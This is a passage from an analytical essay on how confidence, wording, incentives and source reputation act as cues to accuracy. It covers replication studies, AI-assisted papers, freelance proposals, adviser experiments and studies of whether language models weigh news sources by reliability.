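*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text (2020)* reports that good forecasters can be identified from the text of their explanations alone, both among users of an online prediction forum and among analysts who forecast company earnings. I would be careful about counting this as evidence that cues track correctness, since a written explanation contains reasons as well as style. For example, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations (2026)* uses a language model to score explanations for 60 patterns,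 and one of them is whether the forecaster uses past data and statistical reasoning. This report counts that as content, so if that pattern predicts accuracy, it shows only that good reasons go with good forecasts.

### Studies that other researchers repeated

Scientific papers allow a cleaner test, because other teams sometimes repeat a study and record whether they get the same result. In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) collected 299 such attempts in psychology and behavioural economics, of which 42% succeeded. They trained statistical models to predict the outcome from the wording of the original study, from other facts about it, such as the sample size, effect size, p-value and authors' seniority, or from both.

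The measure of success was the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen study that replicated above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. A model using only facts about the study scored 0.696, one using only the wording scored 0.703, and one using both scored 0.725. The wording therefore held about as much information as a long list of facts about the study, and most of it was the same information. The wording adds a little beyond the facts, but in 30% of the random splits of the data, adding it gave no gain.

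We can turn the score for wording into a rough likelihood ratio by assuming that the model's ratings follow bell curves of the same width for studies that replicate and studies that don't. A study that sounds like a typical replicable one then has a ratio of about 1.3, far below the 33 for a confident eyewitness. A ratio of 1.3 raises the chance of replicating from 42% to 49%. A study that sounds better than about five in six of the replicable ones would reach 67%.

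"Confident writing" covers at least two different styles, and only one of them was associated with successful replication. Reports of studies that replicated used more words of certainty such as "all" and "total", more quantities and comparisons, and longer sentences. Reports of studies that failed to replicate were vaguer and more upbeat, with more positive words such as "strong" and "important", more use of "we" and "our", and a story-like structure in which a puzzle builds up and then resolves. Herzenstein and colleagues interpret the first style as a sign that authors trust their results and the second as an attempt to persuade. They suspect that authors often have a hunch about which of their studies are solid.

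Six papers in the sample each contained one study that replicated and one that didn't, so the same authors wrote up both. In these papers, most of the clear differences in wording went in the same direction, which fits the hunch explanation. But the studies that replicated also had stronger statistics, so the authors may simply have been describing better results.

The results for individual word lists are less trustworthy than the overall score. By my count, six of the categories in the tables pass the usual 5% test individually, but with about 60 categories we would expect around three to pass by chance. The replication outcome is also less precise than a yes-or-no verdict suggests. Devezer and Buzbas (2026) point out in *The Difference Between “Replicable” and “Not replicable” is not Itself Scientifically Replicable* that replications are rarely exact copies, so the verdict partly reflects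 differences between the two experiments. All 299 studies had also passed journal review, so we can infer little from these figures about how well wording predicts replication among unreviewed manuscripts.

### Scientific papers after AI writing became cheap

Herzenstein and colleagues advise other researchers to recalibrate their model over time, partly because authors may read about it and change how they write. Language models have since made it much easier for authors to change their prose. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether better papers still tend to have more complex writing.

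They gathered 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three archives, covering January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI assistance, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then searched later abstracts for word choices typical of the rewrites. They measured the complexity of the writing with a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

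Among papers without detected AI help, those with more complex prose were more likely to get published. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex prose were less likely to get published, and this was true in all three archives. Reviewers' scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference, followed the same pattern. The pattern also held when the measure was promotional language instead of complexity. Kusumegi and colleagues plot these relations but don't summarize them in a single number, so the evidence is stronger for the change of direction than for its size.

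A reader who can't tell assisted papers from unassisted ones may learn nothing from complex prose, even if it is informative within each group. In an invented example, complex prose appears in 60% of good unassisted papers and 40% of weak ones, and in 60% of good assisted papers and 80% of weak ones. Its likelihood ratio in favor of a good paper is 1.5 for unassisted papers and 0.75 for assisted ones. If half of the good papers and half of the weak ones are assisted, complex prose appears in 60% of both, so the ratio is 1 and the reader should ignore it.

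People often describe this study as showing that a cue stopped working, but it compares two groups of recent papers with each other. It doesn't follow the same kind of paper from before ChatGPT to after. Several other explanations could account for some of the difference:

- Researchers with weaker results may turn to AI more often. Kusumegi and colleagues say that they can't establish cause.
- An author who pastes in a model's draft untouched keeps all its long words, while a careful author trims them. Complexity among assisted papers might then measure how little editing the author did.
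- Reviewers may mark down prose that sounds like a machine, whatever the quality of the research. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs? (2026)* takes up this question with ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025.
- The detector reads only abstracts and misses text that authors have heavily edited, so the "unassisted" group probably includes some skilled users of AI.

I think the second explanation is quite likely. It would still make the cue less reliable, because complex prose, once a sign of effort, would now suggest a lack of it.

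In later work, *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 21 million abstracts and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler, so "complex writing" no longer describes quite the same kind of prose. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) covers 69,209 health informatics articles and concludes that AI assistance isn't simply a marker of lower quality. That is compatible with the claim by Kusumegi and colleagues, which concerns complexity within the assisted group.

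Peer review is also becoming a less stable measure of quality. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language (2026)* cites an estimate that language models wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Those reviews paid less attention to clarity and more to reproducibility and scalability. Newer models write far better than those available to authors in 2023 and early 2024, so the reversal may have since grown or disappeared.

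### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence comparing writing before and after AI tools comes from the job market. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site added its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

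Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it addressed the job. Proposals that workers had copied from an earlier application got no credit for tailoring. They also recorded how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post, and whether those hired finished the job with a five-star rating.

| | Before ChatGPT | Late March to July 2024 |
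|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a clearly better proposal (one standard deviation) | 25.67 dollars | 14.85 dollars |
| Price cut that helps as much as a clearly better reputation on the site (one standard deviation) | 27.96 dollars | 46.24 dollars |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of proposal score | +1.7 percentage points | 0.0 |
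| Change in the chance of a five-star job for twice the time spent applying | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal was a useful sign because it took some effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to do the job well. Afterwards, time spent applying was still a good sign, but employers can't see it and could no longer infer it from the proposal. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

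The table's estimate of zero is fairly precise. Its margin of error excludes anything above about half a percentage point per point of score, compared with 1.7 earlier. Yet employers in 2024 were still willing to pay for better proposals. They gave this cue about 40% less weight than before, although its value as a predictor of five-star work had fallen to roughly zero. By the accuracy standard, that looks like a mild bias, but employers may have had other reasons to like a tailored proposal, such as expecting the worker to be easier to deal with. They also gave much more weight to reputation. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that journal editors will likewise fall back on authors' names and institutions.

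A proposal that scored three points higher used to raise the chance of getting hired by 30% to 40%, but only by about 10% after the site introduced its AI tool. Other changes may explain the drop. The average job drew 63 applications instead of 29, more of them from workers who had never been hired on the site, and the jobs themselves may have changed. Galdin and Silbert have no similar website without AI to compare with. Still, the same workers' scores jumped in the month the tool arrived, which is consistent with AI being the cause.

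The researchers also see results only for workers who got hired. Someone hired despite a poor proposal probably had other strengths, which makes proposals look less informative than they are. This problem should have been worse before ChatGPT, when employers cared more about proposals, so it is unlikely to explain why the link between proposals and results disappeared afterward.

Galdin and Silbert also estimate that if proposals carried no information, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation based on the earlier data, and nobody has observed hiring change by that much.

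An employer in 2022 could have correctly measured the value of a tailored proposal from thousands of past jobs. The result would have been useless as a guide to 2024, because the employer couldn't have learned from those jobs that the link depended on proposals taking effort to write. A juror makes the same mistake by applying the 97% figure from fair lineups to a case with an unfair one. Before giving a cue the same weight in a new group of speakers, we need to know why it worked in the old group and whether that reason still holds.

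## Experiments on how people use confidence and expertise

Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted only partly after tailored proposals stopped predicting good work, but nobody had told them about the change. In a laboratory, researchers can control how well a cue tracks the truth and how much participants can learn about its reliability, which makes it easier to see which adjustments people make and which they miss.

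### A better source and better evidence

Under the source-reliability model, good evidence should persuade people more when it comes from a good source. Hahn and colleagues first tested this on 97 sixth-form students in South Wales. In one of the dialogues they read, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. Dave read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews". The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be from 0 to 10.

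A more reliable source and more evidence both raised the ratings, and the predicted interaction appeared. The published test statistics imply that ratings were about 2.9 points higher for the journal than for the email. Fifty experiments instead of one added about 2.3 points if Dave had read about them in the journal and 1.3 if he had read about them in the email. The interaction is modest, and many cruder rules that discount reports from doubtful sources would also produce it.

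In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates read the slogan of an energy drink called FIZZ and rated from 0 to 10 their own belief that it would raise their energy. They then read a recommendation and rated their belief again. The recommendation came from a consumer watchdog or a circular email. The strong version gave the glucose content and the results of "independent scientific tests", the weaker one quoted a football team and a tennis player, and the very weak one praised the bubbles and the name.

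The interaction was significant again, but it didn't have the shape that the first experiment would lead us to expect. With the weaker message, the watchdog moved people about 1.8 points further than the email did. With the very weak message its advantage was about one point, and with the strong message the email was ahead by about 0.7. Neither of those last two differences was statistically significant. (The paper prints the interaction's test statistic as 16.16, but its other figures imply about 6.2, so this is probably a misprint. The result is significant either way.)

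Hahn and colleagues argue that none of this conflicts with Bayes' rule, because evidence moves people less as they approach certainty, so a stronger message from a good source may add little. But the average belief after the watchdog's strong message was only 7.6 out of 10, which they interpret as the upper limit on belief when a source is less than fully reliable. If so, the email should have had a lower limit. With only 20 people in each group the estimate is rough, but the data are compatible with a lead for the watchdog of at most about 0.3 points.

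The strong message may have worked equally well from both sources because it cited independent scientific tests. A reader who believes that independent scientists tested the drink is trusting the scientists, so the sender of the email hardly matters. But anyone can claim "independent scientific tests", and a reader of spam has no way to check. We can't tell from the experiment whether the students were too trusting, since that depends on how often such emails invent their results.

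### Pairs with unequal evidence and a shared prize

Ben's deference to Ava in the restaurant example was sensible because they wanted the same outcome. Pulford and colleagues gave pairs of students the same reason to cooperate. In the first of their three experiments, 28 pairs tried to identify a culprit among nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the culprit that the other couldn't see, and on most trials one likeness was good and the other poor. Each pair had two minutes to talk. If both students chose the culprit, they got 40p each. If both chose the same innocent person, they got 20p each, and if they disagreed, they got nothing.

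The better-informed student prevailed on 61% of these trials and the other on 32%, and the pair disagreed on the rest. In a pilot study, people working alone picked the culprit 7% of the time with the poor likenesses and 73% of the time with the good ones. After the discussion, the students with poor likenesses picked him 60% of the time, so they gained a great deal from listening.

The students with good likenesses scored 66%, slightly worse than people had done alone. This may have been a reasonable response to the payoffs rather than a failure to stand by good evidence. A student who couldn't talk a stubborn partner out of the wrong face earned 20p by going along with it and nothing by holding out.

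The pairs could discuss many features of the faces, from earrings to eyebrows, so some of the persuasion may have come from reasons and not from confidence. In the next two experiments, Pulford and colleagues instead had pairs judge which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. This gave them little to discuss, and one pair's entire conversation about a shape was three words long. The better-informed student now prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because a student who guesses between two shapes is right half the time.

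In the third experiment, some of the 39 pairs talked face to face and others typed instant messages from separate rooms. The better-informed student prevailed on 85% of trials, with no detectable difference between talking and typing, so tone of voice and facial expression evidently weren't essential.

The important cue seemed to be who proposed an answer first. Students with strong evidence went first on 73% of trials and their partners on 27%, so going first had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of being the better informed. Students who often went first also tended to prevail more often, whether their evidence was strong or weak. Going first is therefore a good cue among people who share a prize, but people who don't share one can easily fake it. Even with a shared prize, students with weak evidence got their way more often if they rated themselves as dominant and less open to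 new experience.

### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

The pairs could trust confidence because it went with better evidence. To test what happens when it doesn't, researchers have to set the advisers' confidence themselves. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other gave more extreme estimates in the same direction, such as 80% when the first said 65%.

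In all three experiments described in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two thirds would rather hire him. The students also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment they thought he had been right more often, although both advisers had called the same number of stocks correctly.

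Courtroom experiments suggest the opposite. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half of the versions the witness was wrong about when a thief left the victim's room. Students found the sure witness more credible than the unsure one when the witness made no mistake, but less credible when the witness did. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) adds that a prosecution witness who erred but had admitted uncertainty was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a sure witness who made no error.

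In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. They believed the confident witness at first, but switched to the unsure one after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later attributed this to people assuming that confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about how well a particular speaker's confidence matches the facts.

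Bayes' rule can produce the same reversal. Suppose 70% of witnesses are careful. They say "I'm sure" only when they are 95% likely to be right, and otherwise they hedge, and their hedged statements are right 65% of the time. The other 30% are bluffers, who always say they're sure and are right half the time. If we ignore that bluffers say it more often, a sure statement from an unknown witness is about 82% likely to be true. If she turns out to be wrong about something she was sure of, the chance that she is careful falls from 70% to about 19%, because bluffers' sure statements are wrong ten times as often as careful witnesses' are. Her next sure statement is then only about 59% likely to be true. A witness who hedges and turns out to be wrong stays at 65%, because only careful witnesses hedge, so her mistake isn't evidence that she is a bluffer.

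Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suggest several reasons why the students did not penalize the financial adviser for overconfidence. The students had no money at stake, and the two advisers' estimates differed by only about 15 points. The advisers were also right about the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks, and on each of those the bolder estimate was closer to the outcome.

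But the bolder adviser made larger errors on the other six. For a stock with a 65% chance of rising, the average squared error is about 0.23 for a forecast of 65% and 0.25 for a forecast of 80%. Nobody could reliably notice so small a difference over 24 stocks. The students' preference shows that mild overconfidence is hard to detect, but it doesn't show that they ignored evidence of it.

Sah and colleagues then made the difference much larger. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each had an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture. The adviser was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure of every estimate, and was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight each time and could earn more tickets in a prize draw by guessing well.

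On a five-point credibility scale, participants rated inaccurate advisers 2.2 if they were confident and 2.8 if they were unsure. They rated accurate advisers 4.0 if confident and 3.7 if unsure. This pattern agrees with the courtroom experiments. Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved from their first guess toward the adviser's estimate. Participants moved 0.84 of the way toward accurate advisers and still moved 0.54 of the way toward inaccurate ones, who had been wrong five times in a row. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference, so participants ignored confidence that had proved uninformative.

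In the second study, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could learn whether the adviser had been right. Some learned this for free, some never learned it, and some could buy the information before each photograph for one ticket. A perfect guess earned two tickets.

| What participants could learn about the adviser's accuracy | Movement toward a sure adviser | Movement toward an unsure adviser |
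|---|---|---|
| Free after every photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Available for one ticket: people who bought it | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Available for one ticket: people who never bought it | 0.83 | 0.42 |

The difference in the first row isn't statistically significant, and the difference in the second row is large. Without feedback, it is reasonable to follow the more confident adviser more closely, because someone who is 95% sure of a ten-pound range usually has some evidence for it. The last two rows need more caution because participants chose whether to buy.

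The most worrying result is that participants checked less on confident advisers, who also had more influence on them. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, against 53% of those with an unsure one. The first group averaged 0.63 purchases over the five photographs, and the second 1.58.

### Competing to sound sure

Researchers scripted what advisers said in these experiments. In a market, advisers choose how confident to sound, and buyers who reward confidence give them a reason to exaggerate it. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) let participants sell advice to one another. Advisers competed with other sellers in one study, and each had a single customer in another. They were overconfident in both studies and sold more advice because of it, but competition increased their overconfidence. A third study found the same effect of competition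 when some advisers were better than others.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes one of Moore's experiments, in which volunteers won cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they could buy advice from one of four advisers after seeing how sure each one was.

A simple example shows how rivalry would have this effect. If two advisers are each right 70% of the time and customers go to whichever sounds surer, an adviser who honestly says 70% loses every sale to a rival who says 75%. Each has reason to keep going higher than the other until both say 100%. The figure then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and customers are choosing at random while believing that they have chosen well. An adviser with no rival only has to sound good enough to be worth the price.

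Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe the same process among politicians as a confidence "arms race". They accept that confidence justifies voters' support when it is a true sign of competence. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) add that much of this overconfidence may be deliberate, because advisers believe that admitting uncertainty will reduce their influence. If so, training advisers to recognize their own limits won't help much, since many already do.

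According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively rate moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones. Forecasters can also look more expert by being surer about some predictions than about others, even if their average confidence is lower. It is sensible to look for this variation, because an adviser who says 90% about one match and 55% about the next may know which is easier to predict, while one who says 90% about everything isn't distinguishing between them. But advisers can easily fake the variation once they know that customers look for it.

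### Reasoning backward from a speaker's motives

People can discount a speaker before the speaker has made any mistakes if they know what the speaker stands to gain. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, work out how far they should do so. In their model, a speaker recommends something and the listener may act on it. Let $R_L(a)$ be what the listener gets from an action $a$ and $R_S(a)$ what the speaker gets. The speaker values the action at

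$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence. At 0 the speaker cares only about their own reward, and at 1 only about the listener's. The speaker chooses what to say by imagining a naive listener who takes the statement $u$ at face value and then acts, with probabilities $\pi(a\mid u)$:

$$P_S(u) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_a R_{\text{joint}}(a)\,\pi(a\mid u)\Big)$$

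The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the speaker picks the statement with the best consequences. The real listener then reasons backward with Bayes' rule, asking which rewards would have led this speaker to say this:

$$P(R_L\mid u) \propto P_S(u\mid R_S, R_L, \lambda)\,P(R_L)$$

This simple form assumes that the listener knows the speaker's reward and benevolence. A listener who doesn't know them averages over the possibilities, as a reader does when unsure whether a source is reliable.

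Suppose one of two credit cards is worth 1 to the listener and the other is worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Let $\beta$ be 4 and a stranger's benevolence be 0.2. If the stranger gets no bonus for recommending the first card, he recommends it 69% of the time when it is better and 31% of the time when it is worse. A listener who hears him recommend it should therefore be 69% sure that it is better.

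If the stranger gets a bonus worth 1 to him when the listener signs up for the first card, he recommends it 98% of the time when it is better and 92% of the time when it is worse. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.07, which leaves the listener 52% confident that the first card is better. The bonus *explains away* the recommendation, because the stranger would probably have made it even if the card were worse. The same bonus affects a romantic partner with a benevolence of 0.8 much less.

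| Who recommends the card | Listener's belief if there is no bonus | Listener's belief if there is a large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger (benevolence 0.2) | 69% | 52% |
| Partner (benevolence 0.8) | 96% | 92% |

Oktar and colleagues tested these predictions on 626 American adults. In the credit card scenario, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommends a card and earns a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the card was much better for them than other cards, then rated how much each person cared about them and how attractive each bonus was. Other scenarios concerned buying a house and taking a prescribed medicine.

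People trusted kinder speakers more. They trusted speakers less as the bonus grew, especially when the speaker seemed selfish. Oktar and colleagues put the participants' ratings of motives into the model and fitted three other parameters. Across the 16 combinations, the model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for medicines.

Correlations between averages make a model's fit look better than it is for individual answers, which were much noisier. The model accounted for about 32% of their variation. A much simpler rule, in which people subtract the speaker's incentive from the speaker's benevolence, accounted for the same share. The simpler rule also did better in the formal comparison of overall fit, but only because tiny advantages added up over some 10,000 answers. The model was better only at predicting how much each increase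 in the bonus would matter for different speakers. On this evidence alone, people might just be using the subtraction rule.

The second experiment separates the two explanations by making the speaker's gain good news for the listener. Speaker and listener now split the referral bonus equally, high commissions went with houses selling at steep discounts, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success with patients. The model handles this with a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the two rewards go together:

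$$P(R_L = 1\mid R_S = x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\rho) + \rho x$$

If $\rho$ is 0.6 and the speaker's reward is high ($x = 1$), the listener's reward is 80% likely to be high too. A larger incentive should therefore increase trust, but under the subtraction rule it would still reduce trust.

As the model predicts, the 555 participants trusted the recommendation more as the incentive grew. In all three scenarios, the model's correlation with the average answers was 0.96, while the subtraction rule's was negative (between -0.21 and -0.59). Adding the incentive instead of subtracting it could fit these results, but that rule would fail in the first experiment. People would need to know when to add and when to subtract, and that knowledge is most of what the model describes.

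Much of the rise in ratings in the second experiment could reflect the incentive itself and not greater trust in the advice. A listener who gets half of a $1,000 bonus gains $500 by choosing that card, whoever recommends it, and a steep discount makes a house a better deal whatever the agent says. Oktar and colleagues also explained the link between the rewards to participants and excluded 83 people who still didn't understand it. The result shows that people can use information about motives sensibly once they have it and understand it, but real advisers seldom volunteer that information.

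### Bias or inference

These experiments provide little evidence on the first of the four tests for bias, which is whether a cue still affects judges who can verify the answer. Participants could not weigh the people in the photographs. Pulford and colleagues' better-informed students came closest to knowing the answer, but they had a financial reason to give way.

The results on courtroom witnesses and free feedback suggest that people pass the second test, which is whether they respond to how valid a cue is. But those speakers were plainly right or plainly wrong. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) used a finer test. Sixty people watched two advisers guess 120 times whether an alien was on the left or the right, and saw each adviser's confidence and then the true answer. They also saw regular summaries of how often each adviser was right and how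 confident each was. Then they placed 60 bets based only on the two advisers, who always disagreed.

People learned which adviser was more accurate, but they didn't learn to correct for differences in how the advisers expressed confidence. When the advisers were equally sure but one was more accurate, people favoured the accurate one by the equivalent of 13 points of confidence, close to the ideal of 15. When the advisers were equally accurate but one understated his confidence by about 15 points, people should have favoured him at equal stated confidence, because his "70%" meant about 85%. Instead they slightly favoured the other adviser. When one adviser overstated his confidence, people on average took both advisers' stated confidence at face value, though individuals varied widely.

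Stanciu and Fiser also found that people's confidence in their own bets followed the confidence of the adviser they chose and ignored that of the adviser they rejected. This is a clearer error, because if two equally good advisers disagree and both are 90% sure, a bettor should be about 50% sure. A bettor who reports 90% will pass on the chosen adviser's confidence, and the next listener won't learn that the other adviser disagreed.

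The third test is whether the effect persists after people are told that the cue is uninformative. In Sah and colleagues' studies, confidence was unrelated to accuracy, but participants weren't told this and had to learn it from feedback. When feedback was free, the confident advisers' advantage in how far participants moved toward their advice fell from 0.33 to 0.09, so most people did learn it when they didn't have to seek out the evidence. Oktar and colleagues came closer to running this test by telling participants about the speaker's bonus, and participants discounted the advice. People seem to judge advice well when someone shows them a motive or a track record, and less well when they have to look for it.

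The fourth test concerns double counting, and here participants' purchases of feedback are evidence of bias. Not buying can be sensible, since five purchases would have cost half of all the tickets a participant could win. But someone who suspects bluffing learns more by checking the sure adviser, because a wrong answer from someone who claims to be 95% sure is strong evidence of a bluff, while a wrong answer from someone who is 30% sure is expected. Participants checked the unsure adviser more. Sah and colleagues let them check the adviser and not an argument, so this isn't quite the double counting in which a confident tone makes a reader scrutinize the reasons less, but confidence increased an adviser's influence both directly and by reducing checking.

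Lighter checking also makes bluffing more profitable. The pharmacologist who earned $5,000 for each signature signed honestly because, with a 2% chance of exposure, signing for a dangerous drug would have cost her $10,000 on average. If a flat, confident tone reduced checks on her notes by the same proportion as it reduced purchases of feedback, from 1.58 to 0.63, her chance of exposure would fall to about 0.8% and the average cost to about $4,000, so she would make more money by signing for every drug.

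## Whether language models weigh sources by their reliability

People stopped favouring confident advisers once they saw, over a series of photographs, how often the advisers were right. A language model learns about sources mostly from text, which covers thousands of sources but rarely records which of them turned out to be right.

### What a model can learn about sources from text

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and it predicts better if it distinguishes between sources. For example, a health ministry's leaflet and an anonymous forum post about the same drug will probably continue differently. Learning how other writers treat a source also improves prediction. If articles that cite the ministry mostly go on to agree with it, while articles that cite the forum often correct it, a model that has learned this pattern has something close to an estimate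 of each source's cue validity.

But nothing in this stage of training checks whether claims are true. The model learns how writers respond to a source, which matches the source's accuracy only to the extent that the writers judged it well. Writers also quote famous sources more often than obscure ones, so a model could easily learn to weigh sources by fame instead of reliability. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) take the position in *Whose Facts Win?* that training data reflect people's credibility preferences and that models learn them implicitly.

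Mammen and colleagues found a sign that models link the way experts write with the titles they hold. They prepared correct answers in several styles, from a professor's to a high-school student's, without naming any author, and measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between the two extremes. They subtracted this difference while the model answered questions on which a "board-certified physician" had endorsed a wrong option. This weakened the title's effect, and accuracy rose back towards its level without any endorsement. Models would learn such a link from human text, because people with titles tend to write differently. Since the endorsements were wrong, deferring less could only help, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy the models would lose when the physician is right.

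### Invented sources and repeated claims

If models learn about kinds of source, their preferences should extend to unfamiliar sources. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) on invented people, buildings and companies. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality, and asked it to pick an answer. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual, and measured how much these labels changed the probability of each answer.

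Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, while an academic title made only a small difference. These results don't show whether the ranking is accurate, because an invented person has no true nationality. Ranking agencies first is at least sensible, since the researchers matched them to the facts in question. For a person's details, the agency might be a civil registry, which would hold the records.

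The experiments on repetition are easier to judge. The researchers showed models a table from a government agency and a conflicting table from a social media user, which appeared twice. The second copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the opinion of the guru's blind follower, so it adds no evidence. Yet all the models switched to the repeated claim, with an average shift of about 30 points.

With two different users, each with their own table, the shift was about 34 points. That could be reasonable, because two sources can together outweigh a more reliable one. If each user has a ratio of 2 and the agency a ratio of 3, the combined evidence favours the users by 4 to 3. But when the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the shift was only about 6 points and the models stayed with the agency. The evidence is the same in both layouts, so no beliefs about users and agencies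 can justify both answers. The models are therefore incoherent, which we can tell without knowing which table is true. Someone could also exploit this by posting the same thing twice.

Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the extra copy worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72% of the model's original preference between sources.

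### Real news sites

Ashkinaze and colleagues chose 132 real news websites and measured each site's reliability with a composite of existing ratings. They picked 22 sites for each combination of three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability, so popular and obscure sites in the sample were equally likely to be unreliable.

They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that one of the sites had given a certain answer and asked for its updated answer. The site's supposed answer was the correct answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The team ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

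Ashkinaze and colleagues start from three axioms about how a model should respond and define a measure for each. Let $P_1$ be the model's first answer, $P_2$ its revised answer, $C$ the site's claim and $T$ the truth.

- *Source discernment*: the model should move further for a more reliable source. The measure is the rank correlation between the size of the update, $|P_1-P_2|$, and the site's reliability.
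- *Truth discernment*: the model should move further when the claim would bring it closer to the truth. The measure is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the improvement on offer, $|P_1-T|-|C-T|$. If the truth is 40 and the model first said 30, a claim of 40 offers an improvement of 10 and a claim of 80 offers −30.
- *Correct defence*: the model should keep a correct answer when a source makes a wrong claim. The measure is how often it does.

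In a survey, 299 American chatbot users endorsed all three axioms. The survey shows what users want from a model, but it isn't evidence that the axioms lead to accurate answers.

Source discernment was close to zero for every model, ranging from 0.019 to 0.06. Across all models, the correlation between update size and a site's popularity was 0.07, about twice the 0.03 for reliability. Both correlations are tiny, and the larger accounts for about half a percent of the variation in ranks. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learned popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

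The correlations may understate the effect of sources because they pool questions with small answers and questions with very large ones, and a large answer allows a large update whatever the source. A second measure avoids this by comparing updates on the same question with the same degree of error. It is the share of pairs in which the more reliable site produced the larger update, with a tie counted as half. The result was 51% or 52%, against 50% by chance. But ties pull this score toward 50%. If the updates were equal in 80% of pairs, a score of 52% would mean that the more reliable site produced the larger update in 60% of the rest.

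The models differed much more in how they handled the claims themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a truth discernment of −0.25, meaning it tended to shift its answer more in response to claims that made the answer worse, and it kept only 53% of its correct answers. GPT-5 scored 0.22 and kept 92%. Newer and larger models did better on both measures but not on source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model assess a claim, while assessing a source takes knowledge about that source.

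A model that already knows the answer should ignore the source, since the source's claim adds no information. That can explain only part of the result, because the models' first answers were wrong in nearly two thirds of the trials. Another possible justification is that the ratings describe news reporting, and a good newspaper may be hardly more reliable than a bad one on the ratio of pupils to teachers in Angola in 1984.

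This design addresses the second of the four tests for bias, which is whether a judge responds to how valid a cue is. The sites differed in reliability, but the models updated almost as much for any site as for a reputable one. Excessive respect for authority would instead have made them update too much for reputable sites.

### What changed when models had to rate the source

Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1, then move a lot for reliable sites and little for unreliable ones. Source discernment was 0.089, about three times the overall figure but still low. The correlation rose to 0.46 when the researchers used the model's own rating instead of the measured reliability.

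The models applied a rule, though an imperfect one, to their own opinions of the sites. Like the reader who trusted the marketing agency's signatures, they reasoned fairly coherently from wrong estimates of reliability.

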